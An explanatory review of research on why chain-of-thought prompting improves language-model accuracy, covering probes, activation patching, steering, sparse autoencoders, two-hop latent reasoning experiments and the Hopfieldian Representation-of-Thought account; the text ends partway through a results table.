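# Why chain-of-thought prompting works: explanations from a language model's internal concept representations

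## What chain-of-thought prompting changes inside a model

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before its final answer. A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It writes by repeatedly choosing one piece and adding it to the text. Direct prompting, the usual comparison, asks for the answer alone. On many problems, especially arithmetic, a model gets far more answers right when it writes the steps, even though its parameters haven't changed. Researchers disagree about why. Some explain the improvement through concept representations, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that stand for something like "Texas" or "solve this step by step".

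### From worked examples to unprompted steps

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with problems like this one. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. How many apples does it have? The model answered 27 when prompted directly. When it first wrote the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, it answered 9.

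Researchers got models to write out steps by using a few-shot prompt, which opens with a few solved examples. Each example included a worked solution, and the model followed the same pattern on the new question. With eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. With examples that gave only the answers, it solved 17.9%. In 2022, models much below 100 billion parameters gained nothing from this method because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. That limit no longer holds for newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, scored 9% on GSM8K under direct prompting and 85% with steps.

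Chain-of-thought prompting also works without examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to extract the answer. This zero-shot form raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The added sentence contains no example of a solution and no information about the problem or the arithmetic it requires, so the improvement must rely on abilities that were already in the model's parameters from training.

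Both forms are now mostly out of use. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, OpenAI had trained its o1 models by the end of 2024 to write a long CoT before answering, and the strongest open models now do so by default. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Many experiments on why CoT works still use models without this training, because a short instruction can turn their step-by-step reasoning on or off.

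### The path of one token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the token after "23 − 20 =", a transformer model turns every token so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state.

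A layer changes the hidden state in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier positions: the model scores how well each earlier position matches what the current one is looking for, and adds a weighted mix of their contents. At the equals sign, attention can fetch the 23, the 20 and the minus. Then a feed-forward network works on each position separately. In the notation of Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, slightly rearranged, it computes

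h = W_down · Act(W_up · h̃),

where h̃ is the state after attention, the two W's are learned matrices, and Act is a simple nonlinear function. The entries between the two matrices are the network's "neurons". The layer adds h to the running vector and hands it on. After the last layer the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary and picks one, often simply the most probable. Here that is "3".

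The model now takes the 3 back in as input at the first layer. The 3 gets its own vector, which passes through the layers, and later positions can attend to it. Much of the dispute depends on this feedback. Attention at a given layer can only use what earlier positions had computed by the layer below. Layer 5 at the next position therefore can't use a result from layer 30 unless the model writes it out, because only the chosen word carries information from the top layers back to the bottom.

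Under direct prompting, the model has to answer as soon as the question ends, so it must do both the subtraction and the addition in one pass through the layers, helped by whatever it worked out while processing the question. CoT prompting adds new text, including the digit 3, and new hidden states at every token of that text, which later positions can attend to. It also adds computation, because generating *m* tokens takes *m* sequential passes through the network (Kurtulush, 2026, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*). The extra passes matter for serial computation, in which each operation needs the result of the one before it, because a single pass has only a fixed number of layers.

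Across 25 tasks, Mehrafarin and Konstas found that Llama 3.1 8B wrote about one token per question under direct prompting and 197 with CoT, while its mean accuracy rose from 46% to 69%. Yang and colleagues found that under CoT prompts six models spread their probability over fewer candidate tokens, and that fewer neurons were active on open-ended tasks but more on tasks with a fixed set of answers. Comparing these two kinds of prompt can't show which change improved accuracy, because the text, internal states and amount of computation all differ between the runs. The internal differences are correlates of CoT and could be either causes of the improvement or by-products.

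### Three explanations and a changed digit

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three explanations of why CoT helps. In the internal-state explanation, CoT helps because of the hidden states that the prompt activates and the written steps update. The text partially reports those states or is a way of changing them. In the text explanation, the model reasons with the content of the written steps. In the computation explanation, the benefit comes from the extra forward passes, regardless of the tokens' content. Wang rightly objects that most experiments change more than one of these factors at a time.

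Some of their predictions differ. An experimenter could stop the model after its first line about the apples, change the 3 to a 4, and let it continue.

- If the model reasons with the text, the answer should become 10.
- If only the amount of computation counts, the answer should stay at 9 about as often as before, since the number of tokens is the same.
- If hidden states carry the reasoning, the answer should go with them. It may stay at 9 where earlier states already hold the right remainder, and overwriting those states should move the answer even while the page still reads 3.

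The explanations are more closely connected than this suggests. A written word can affect the answer only through the hidden states it produces, and those states exist only because the model made the extra passes. A defender of the internal-state explanation can accept that the changed digit matters, and say that it does so by changing the states. The dispute is then about where an intervention has the most effect, which may well vary from task to task.

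Wei and colleagues tried to distinguish between the candidate explanations in 2022 by varying only the prompt. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, one for each character in the equation that solves the problem. It scored about the same as with direct prompting, which is evidence that extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit of CoT. The test is weak, though, because the row was much shorter than a normal CoT and the models probably hadn't learned to use dots in training. In another variant, the worked steps came after the answer, and accuracy again stayed near the baseline. For these models, having worked solutions in the prompt, and whatever hidden states they activate, was not enough, and the steps had to come before the answer.

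### Four ways of looking inside

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from a hidden state. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the state by a learned weight, add up the products and turn the sum into a probability. One could train a probe on thousands of problems like the one about the apples to predict the intermediate result from the hidden state at the position where the model must answer directly. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the state contains the intermediate result, though the model may not use it.

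**Activation patching** copies hidden states from one run into another to see how the output changes. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran each question once with CoT and once with direct prompting. They saved the hidden state at every CoT token in three late layers and used these states, one at a time, to replace the state from which the direct run produces its first answer token. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B made the direct run answer correctly. A linear probe could distinguish the successful states from the rest, with a mean score of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The layers they used are close to the output (27, 29 and 31 of Llama's 32), so some of the successful patches may have carried over little more than the answer itself.

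**Steering** adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, to change its behaviour. Researchers often get the vector by averaging the states from two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Mehrafarin and Konstas used a similar method. For each question, they took the mean of the states that had recovered the answer, subtracted half the mean of those that had not, and rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Llama's mean accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with CoT, and it wrote only 19 tokens per question. The comparison with CoT is unfair because sorting the states requires knowing the correct answer in advance. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The experiment shows that for most questions some state leads the direct prompt to the right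 answer, but it doesn't show how a model would find that state without help.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few components from a large learned set:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, *b* is a constant vector, and for any one state nearly all the *a*'s are zero. Each component is called a feature. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature's *a* is large and give the feature a label, such as "arithmetic" or "first step of a solution". The label is a guess from examples, which they can test by steering with the feature, turning its *a* up or down while the model runs.

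These methods support different claims, which papers sometimes conflate. Information is *present* if a probe can read it. It is *necessary* if the model's performance drops when an experimenter removes or overwrites it, and *sufficient* if adding it to a run that lacked it produces the performance. In the apple problem, a probe that finds "3" in the hidden states shows presence. If erasing that information made the model lose the correct answer, that would show necessity, at least for that prompt. If patching it into a failing direct run produced 9, that would show sufficiency. Even that would not show that CoT ordinarily works by supplying that state, since a model can have more than one route to an answer. Wang therefore gives less weight to evidence from probes alone than to evidence from interventions.

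### The tasks on which the steps help

CoT helps mainly on symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks, and any explanation of why it works has to account for this. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of CoT with direct prompting from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as following an algorithm or keeping track of objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, mean accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without. They found the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. They also separated setting up a problem from solving it, and found that CoT mainly improved the solving, though a conventional symbolic solver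 did even better at that step.

The same split appears in Kurtulush's newer measurements of three models from 2024. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with direct prompting and then with CoT.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
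| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Within a benchmark, direct accuracy fell as problems needed more serial steps, while accuracy with CoT stayed roughly level. This is consistent with the steps doing serial work that does not fit into a single pass. It is equally consistent with the text explanation, because problems with more steps also have more intermediate results to write down. The near-zero gains on ARC are hard to interpret because the models score so high without steps that there is little left to gain, and the questions may have been in their training data. CoT can also lower accuracy. The smaller Qwen model lost 29 points on programs, and Mehrafarin and Konstas saw Llama 3.1 8B fall from 63% to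 53% on a film-recommendation task.

Results are broadly similar for models trained to write steps. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026), a Lenovo study, compared 27 model configurations by how much accuracy they gained relative to the extra tokens they wrote. This ratio was highest for competition mathematics and low for difficult knowledge questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models with reasoning mode off and on. Turning it on raised Qwen3-235B's score from 96.9% to 98.3% on simple questions and from 18.9% to 55.5% on hard ones. The gain on hard questions is partly due to task selection, because the benchmark kept only hard tasks on which a small model with reasoning beat Qwen3-235B without it. Qwen3-235B also wrote about 1,500 tokens per hard problem with reasoning off, so the scores on hard questions compare long answers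 with very long ones.

The 2024 pattern no longer quite holds for factual recall. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning improved Gemini-3-Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. Earlier tests may have missed the effect because they used multiple-choice questions, on which models already did well, or because their models weren't trained to reason. Recalling where the band Oasis played its first show doesn't require deriving anything in stages, so carrying out serial steps cannot fully explain why CoT helps with such questions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) tests two other explanations: that the additional tokens allow more internal computation before the answer, and that the model first writes down related facts, which make the right one easier to retrieve.

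## Two-hop questions: the intermediate concept with and without written text

Answering "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" takes two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, where each hop is one fact the model has to look up, and they call Texas the bridge entity because it links the two facts. With CoT, a model can write "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers. Under direct prompting, it has to produce "Austin" immediately, so any use it makes of Texas happens in its hidden states. Two-hop questions are a convenient test of the internal-state explanation because an experimenter knows which concept to look for, even in a run where the model never writes the word.

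### Texas without the word

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for such unwritten steps with prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, they checked whether a model recalled the singer, Stevie Wonder, more strongly when the prompt described him indirectly than when it described someone else. They tested separately whether the model used what it knew about him to complete the prompt, and treated passing both tests as a sign of two-hop reasoning. A model could pass both and still get the mother's name another way, such as from a sentence in its training data that mentions her alongside the song. Stronger evidence comes from changing the concept inside the model and checking whether the answer changes with it.

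Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with the Dallas question. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. Because its neurons are hard to interpret, they built a replacement model in which 30 million learned features, similar to those of an SAE, replace the feed-forward networks. They then traced which features raised which others as the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas raised features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", raised features that make the model say "Austin". They also found a shortcut that skipped the Texas features.

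The replacement model is only an approximation, so they tested these links in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. For the most direct test, they ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and noted which features stood for California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

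The prompt still said Dallas, and neither state's name appeared in the text, so the model's answer followed a concept it had never read or written. This is evidence that the model used the concept as well as representing it. However, this is only one prompt, and a favourable one. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. When they replaced Texas with something other than a US state, they sometimes had to amplify the new features more strongly to change the answer.

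### How often the swap works

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how often such swaps work in newer Claude models. They needed a way to find the direction for a word at any layer. Using 1,000 prompts, they calculated how a small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes the final-layer states at that position and all later ones. The average is a matrix for each layer:

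J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions, with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying W_U, the matrix that turns final states into token scores, by J_ℓ gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens.

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the output. They then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions each hidden state contained and exchanged the two amounts. With the two directions as the columns of a matrix V, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse, the new state is

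h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

and σ swaps the two entries of c. Everything else in the state stays as it was. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

Across 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category made the matching new answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that this swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has worked out the answer. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", and the swap worked by changing the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

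They also checked whether these word directions affect the answer more than the rest of the hidden state does. For each bridge entity, they built a probe without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the entity and subtracting the average over all entities. They split the probe into a part that a few word directions can express and a remainder. The word part accounted for about 10–15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it alone changed the answer in 61% of trials over 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when they held the word part at its original value. A probe could therefore detect Texas mostly from parts of the hidden state that have little effect on the answer, which is a reason to be careful with evidence from probes.

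The model can also use the same concept for different second hops. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, it gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Swaps were less reliable across countries, months, animals and number words, where 76 of 192 succeeded, or 101 when they doubled the strength. They failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and swaps of number words succeeded least often.

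### When Texas arrives too late

Writing the word "Texas" can help even a model that can represent Texas silently, and one reason is the order of the layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers and can look up state capitals only in the first 18. If "Texas" appears in the hidden states by layer 9, attention can carry it to the end of the prompt in time for the lookup. If it appears at layer 20, the remaining layers can't supply the capital, so the model gets the answer wrong even though it has stored both facts and represented the right intermediate concept.

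Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, argue that this often happens. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each of six models, they removed queries that the model could answer with part of the question missing. They would drop the Dallas question, for example, if the model said "Austin" after "The capital of the state is" or "The capital of Dallas is". They then compared queries a model answered correctly with queries it got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately.

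To find where the bridge entity appears, researchers copied a hidden state into a different prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder. If the model fills in the placeholder with a description of John Lennon, the state encodes John Lennon. They could read the bridge entity at the position of the starting name ("Imagine", or "Dallas" in the running example) in 41–78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5. When it answered incorrectly, the averages were 11.9 and 17.2.

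Biran and colleagues tested their explanation with **back-patching**, which takes a hidden state from a later layer, puts it at the same position in an earlier layer, and lets the model continue from there. The model can then use the earlier layers again without any change to its parameters or the prompt. The table shows when the bridge entity first appeared at the starting name, and how many failures back-patching could correct at each of two positions.

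| Model (layers) | Mean layer, correct answers | Mean layer, failures | Corrected at starting name | Corrected at end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

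These success rates are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any combination of a later and an earlier layer gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has about 500 combinations, so some successes could be luck. The timing evidence is also mixed, because in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the correct answers. Still, for many questions the model already had the information it needed, and running some of its layers again was enough to produce the right answer.

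Writing the intermediate step has a similar effect. When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", the token "Texas" goes back in at the first layer. The model can then use all its layers to answer the remaining one-hop question about the capital of Texas. The written word conveys only which token the model produced, which is less information than the whole vector copied in a back-patch, but no experimenter has to find the right pair of layers. Biran and colleagues expect CoT prompting to be far more effective than back-patching for answering questions correctly.

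Questions with more hops are harder to answer without CoT. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models to answer such questions without CoT and found that the number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, while the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. They also give a theoretical explanation for the growth in layers.

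### Two facts that a model cannot combine

Layer order is probably only part of the explanation. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers beforehand. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They used 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without CoT. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, which the models had to combine in the test.

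Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts and could generally combine them with CoT, but did no better than chance without it. Balesni and colleagues point out that layer order alone can't explain this failure. If the model stored the facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%.

They then tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B. They trained only layers 0–12 on facts about spouses and only layers 12–24 on facts about birthplaces, then trained the whole model on two-hop questions. This didn't help, and neither did an additional training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in the middle of the network.

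The models did succeed without CoT when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They also succeeded when one fact was real and learned in the original training. For example, a model taught that a fictional person named Kevin likes Python best could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. So the failure with two invented facts may be partly an effect of teaching facts through a short period of extra training, and it doesn't show that models are unable to reason without writing out the steps.

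One possible reason is that the model learned to recall "Hay was born in Showing" in response to the written name "Hay", and the internal representation it computes for Russ's spouse is too different to trigger the same memory. Writing "Hay" would then both return the concept to the first layer and put it in a form the model can use. Biran and colleagues corrected many failures by back-patching, without adding a word, which suggests that the written form isn't always necessary. But their questions were about real people and places, which appear in many contexts in training text.

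Later papers have not settled this question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models retrieved the right bridge entity but the higher layers often didn't use it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the hops follow the order of the layers. They seem to in at least one case. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, saw 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens in successively later layers, and confirmed the order with activation patching. But this problem is arithmetic with the numbers in the prompt, and recalling facts may work differently.

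### What current models manage without writing

How well a model answers two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step depends heavily on the kind of fact. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* used questions whose starting point and answer were unlikely to have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate concept was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. The Dallas question is probably one of the easier ones, because its intermediate concept is a well-known state. The result for years may be related to the weak results for number words in the swaps by Gurnee and colleagues, although a year and a small number are different kinds of concept.

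Accuracy also depends on whether the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops, although they knew every individual fact. When the facts were in the prompt under invented names, they scored at least 94% on questions of up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two were at chance. When the facts in the prompt used real names, the models could also use their memory, and they scored 36–71% at six hops.

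Layer order could explain part of this difference. A fact in the prompt is available through attention, so the model doesn't need to reach the layers that store it. But having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. On abstract graphs, the same three models almost always correctly named a neighbour of the starting point, but correctly named a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time.

*Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best frontier models can reliably track data over five or six hops without CoT. That is more hops than the memory results in *ImplicitHop* would suggest, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because tracking data may be easier than recalling a new fact at each hop.

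*Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens and tested them on about the simplest two-hop question possible. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then listed three more people, each matched to one of the first three with the same birth year. The models had to answer when one of the second three was born. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, and changes to the wording and the network design didn't help. Models learn to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step only after a lot of training. Even the strong models in *ImplicitHop* mostly lose the ability after a few hops from memory, so CoT has plenty of room to improve on it.

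### What writing the word adds

Gurnee and colleagues also compared reasoning with and without written steps. They removed the ten most active word directions from Sonnet 4.5's hidden states at each position across a band of layers. In the most severe version, accuracy on their two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a text were almost unaffected. On GSM8K, the intervention did substantially less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its hidden states.

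The design of the experiment favours CoT to some extent. To avoid blocking the output itself, Gurnee and colleagues did not remove any word that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. An intermediate result is one of those tokens when the model is about to write it, so the intervention leaves it in place. A model that answers directly never comes close to writing the intermediate result, so the intervention can remove it. The comparison still fits the idea that written steps reduce the need to hold a concept internally, but it probably exaggerates the difference.

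The evidence on the Dallas question favours the internal-state explanation. Swapping the concept of Texas for California changes the answer while the text stays the same, and writing "Texas" gives that concept a second pass through the layers. The evidence for the effect of writing is less direct, because the two-hop swaps used runs where the model answered without writing the intermediate step. The claim that the written word works through the same concept therefore rests mainly on back-patching and on how a transformer processes its own output.

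The text explanation still partly applies here, because the written word determines which concept returns to the first layer. A model that wrote "Dallas is in California" might well go on to answer "Sacramento". Extra computation alone explains the two-hop case less well, because a row of dots would give the model more positions to work with but wouldn't bring a concept from layer 20 back to layer 1.

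## The Hopfieldian account: a prompt as movement between representation spaces

In two-hop questions, the concept that matters is about the question's subject, such as Texas or a spider. "Let's think step by step" doesn't mention the subject, so if it works by activating a concept, that concept must be about how to answer. Lijie Hu's group proposed an explanation of this kind, using terms from neuroscience. *A Hopfieldian View-based Interpretation for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, June 2024) describes a CoT prompt as a stimulus that activates concepts the model learned in training. In *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, October 2024), the group described reasoning as movement between representation spaces and tried to produce the prompt's effect by changing hidden states directly.

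### Two ways to explain cognition

Both versions start from a contrast in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (Barack and Krakauer, 2021). The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by neurons and their connections. Each neuron transforms the signals it receives and passes on the result, so explaining a behaviour means tracing the circuit that produces it.

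The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains cognition by the joint activity of many neurons. The activity of a thousand neurons at one moment is a point in a space with a thousand dimensions. The points that matter for a task lie in a much smaller space within it, called a representation space. On this view, thinking is movement within representation spaces or from one to another. The movement often leads to an attractor, a state that nearby states approach over time. For example, a network could recognise a face in a blurred picture by moving from the state the picture causes to the attractor for that face.

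Hu and colleagues match the terms to a language model as follows.

| Neuroscience | Language model |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | The instruction or solved examples that prompt the model to write steps |
| Neural population | The change in hidden states that the stimulus causes at the end of the prompt |
| Representation space | The main direction of that change in one layer |
| Action | The model's response |

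The analogy explains little by itself, because even unhelpful prompts change a model's hidden states. Adding the claim that one particular change causes the higher accuracy makes it a testable version of the internal-state explanation.

### The prompt as evidence for a concept

The June version states the idea as a formula for the probability of a response r to a prompt p:

P(r | p) = ∫ P(r | c, p) P(c | p) dc.

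Here c is a latent concept, one that the model infers without anyone naming it. Hu and colleagues take this idea from Xie and colleagues (2022), who explained learning from examples in a prompt as Bayesian inference. According to that work, models learn during training concepts that describe whole documents, and use them to keep a text coherent. A concept could be a topic, such as medicine, or a manner of writing, such as careful reasoning.

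Suppose there are only two concepts, "careful reasoning" and "quick reply", and a model answers correctly 90% of the time under the first and 50% of the time under the second (these numbers are invented). If a plain question gives careful reasoning a probability of 0.3, accuracy is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50% = 62%. If adding "Let's think step by step" raises that probability to 0.8, accuracy rises to 82%, even though the model is no more accurate under either concept.

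The formula isn't evidence for this account, because it holds for any variable c. It also allows the prompt to affect the response either by changing which concept is active, through P(c | p), or by changing the response while the concept stays the same, through P(r | c, p). The account is right only if most of the benefit comes from changing the concept. Hu and colleagues estimated neither term, because they thought searching over individual concepts would take too much computation. They looked for a direction in the hidden states instead, and the October version dropped the formula.

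### From paired prompts to a direction

The method follows earlier work on steering by Zou and colleagues (2023). In the October version, Hu and colleagues chose 128 training questions and wrote each as a pair of prompts, p⁺ and p⁻. In the zero-shot case, p⁺ has "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's reply and p⁻ doesn't. In the few-shot case, p⁺ has solved examples before the question. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt in the last five layers, and for each layer k they subtracted one state from the other:

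h̃_k = h_k(p⁺) − h_k(p⁻).

They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the 128 differences. PCA finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept only the first component, R_k, a vector of length 1, because they assumed that one direction corresponds to one concept.

They used R_k for two purposes. To steer a model, they changed its hidden states in those five layers to

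h′_k = h_k + αR_k,

where α sets the strength. They call this Representation-of-Thought. To find errors in a written solution, they fed the model the prompt and the first i tokens of its answer, and calculated

score = h_k · R_k − δ,

where δ is a threshold, averaged over the five layers. If the score drops below zero at a token, the method marks that token as a reasoning error.

The zero-shot pairs have a flaw that affects both uses. One prompt ends with the full stop after "step by step" and the other with the colon that opens the model's reply, so some of the difference between their hidden states may come from the punctuation. The last layers also largely determine the next word, so R_k may partly encode which word usually follows. Steering with a single sparse feature is a narrower intervention than adding a direction that mixes everything that differs between two prompts.

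### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. For one question, the state is (1, 2) without the instruction and (6, 12) with it, a difference of (5, 10). For a second question, it moves from (2, 1) to (13, 3), a difference of (11, 2). The line through the origin that best fits both differences has direction R = (0.8, 0.6), which is also the direction of their average, (8, 6).

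The model now writes a solution, with δ = 10, as in the October version. At one token the state is (12, 8). Its projection on R is 12 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.6 = 14.4, so the score is 4.4 and the token passes. At the next token the state is (9, 3), the projection is 9 and the score is −1, so the method marks an error. Steering with α = 5 changes (9, 3) to (13, 6), which scores 4. Steering always raises the score by exactly α, so a higher score after steering is not evidence that the reasoning improved.

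The example also shows a problem with how Hu and colleagues interpret the score. They take a negative score to mean that the state is far from the representation space. With a single direction, that space is the line through the origin along R. The state (4, 3) lies on this line but scores −5, while (30, −20) is 34 units away from it and scores +2. The score therefore measures how far a state extends along R, not its distance from the space.

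PCA can also return the wrong direction altogether. Standard PCA first subtracts the average from every vector. In the example, this leaves (−3, 4) and (3, −4), so the first component becomes (−0.6, 0.8), at right angles to the instruction's average shift. This component describes how the instruction's effect varies between questions. Hu and colleagues do not say whether they subtracted the average or how they avoided this problem.

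Their rule for the sign of α is also odd. It gives α the same sign as the current state's projection on R_k, so steering makes that projection larger in magnitude. If R_k points towards the states with the instruction and the plain prompt's state has a negative projection, steering moves the plain prompt's state further away from the states with the instruction.

### What steering did to accuracy

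The two versions tested steering differently. In June, Hu and colleagues added the direction to runs that already had a CoT prompt. They steered the last ten layers of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on seven datasets. Accuracy averaged over the three models rose on every dataset, by 0.04 to 3.81 points. The largest gain was on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra questions, where 3.81 points is about ten questions. Some individual scores fell, such as Mistral's on tracking coin flips, from 50.80% to 48.95%. Small gains on top of CoT can't show why CoT helps, because both runs included the prompt.

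In October, Hu and colleagues compared the question alone, the question with a CoT prompt, and steering. Their description of steering refers to a CoT prompt, but the results suggest that they steered the plain question. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B scored 26.00% with the question alone and 25.55% with steering, but only 4.62% with few-shot CoT, where it mostly repeated the examples. On Random Letter, a task of picking out letters from names, few-shot CoT raised its accuracy from 20.33% to 31.00%, while steering left it at 20.33%. If the steered runs had included the examples, steering would have had to cancel their harm on GSM8K and their benefit on Random Letter. In June, when the examples were certainly present, steering raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 5.00% to 5.16%.

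The table gives the October results for Llama-3-8B, in per cent.

| Dataset | Question alone | Zero-shot CoT | Zero-shot steering | Few-shot CoT | Few-shot steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 73.31 | 74.45 | 74.83 | 72.02 | 74.37 |
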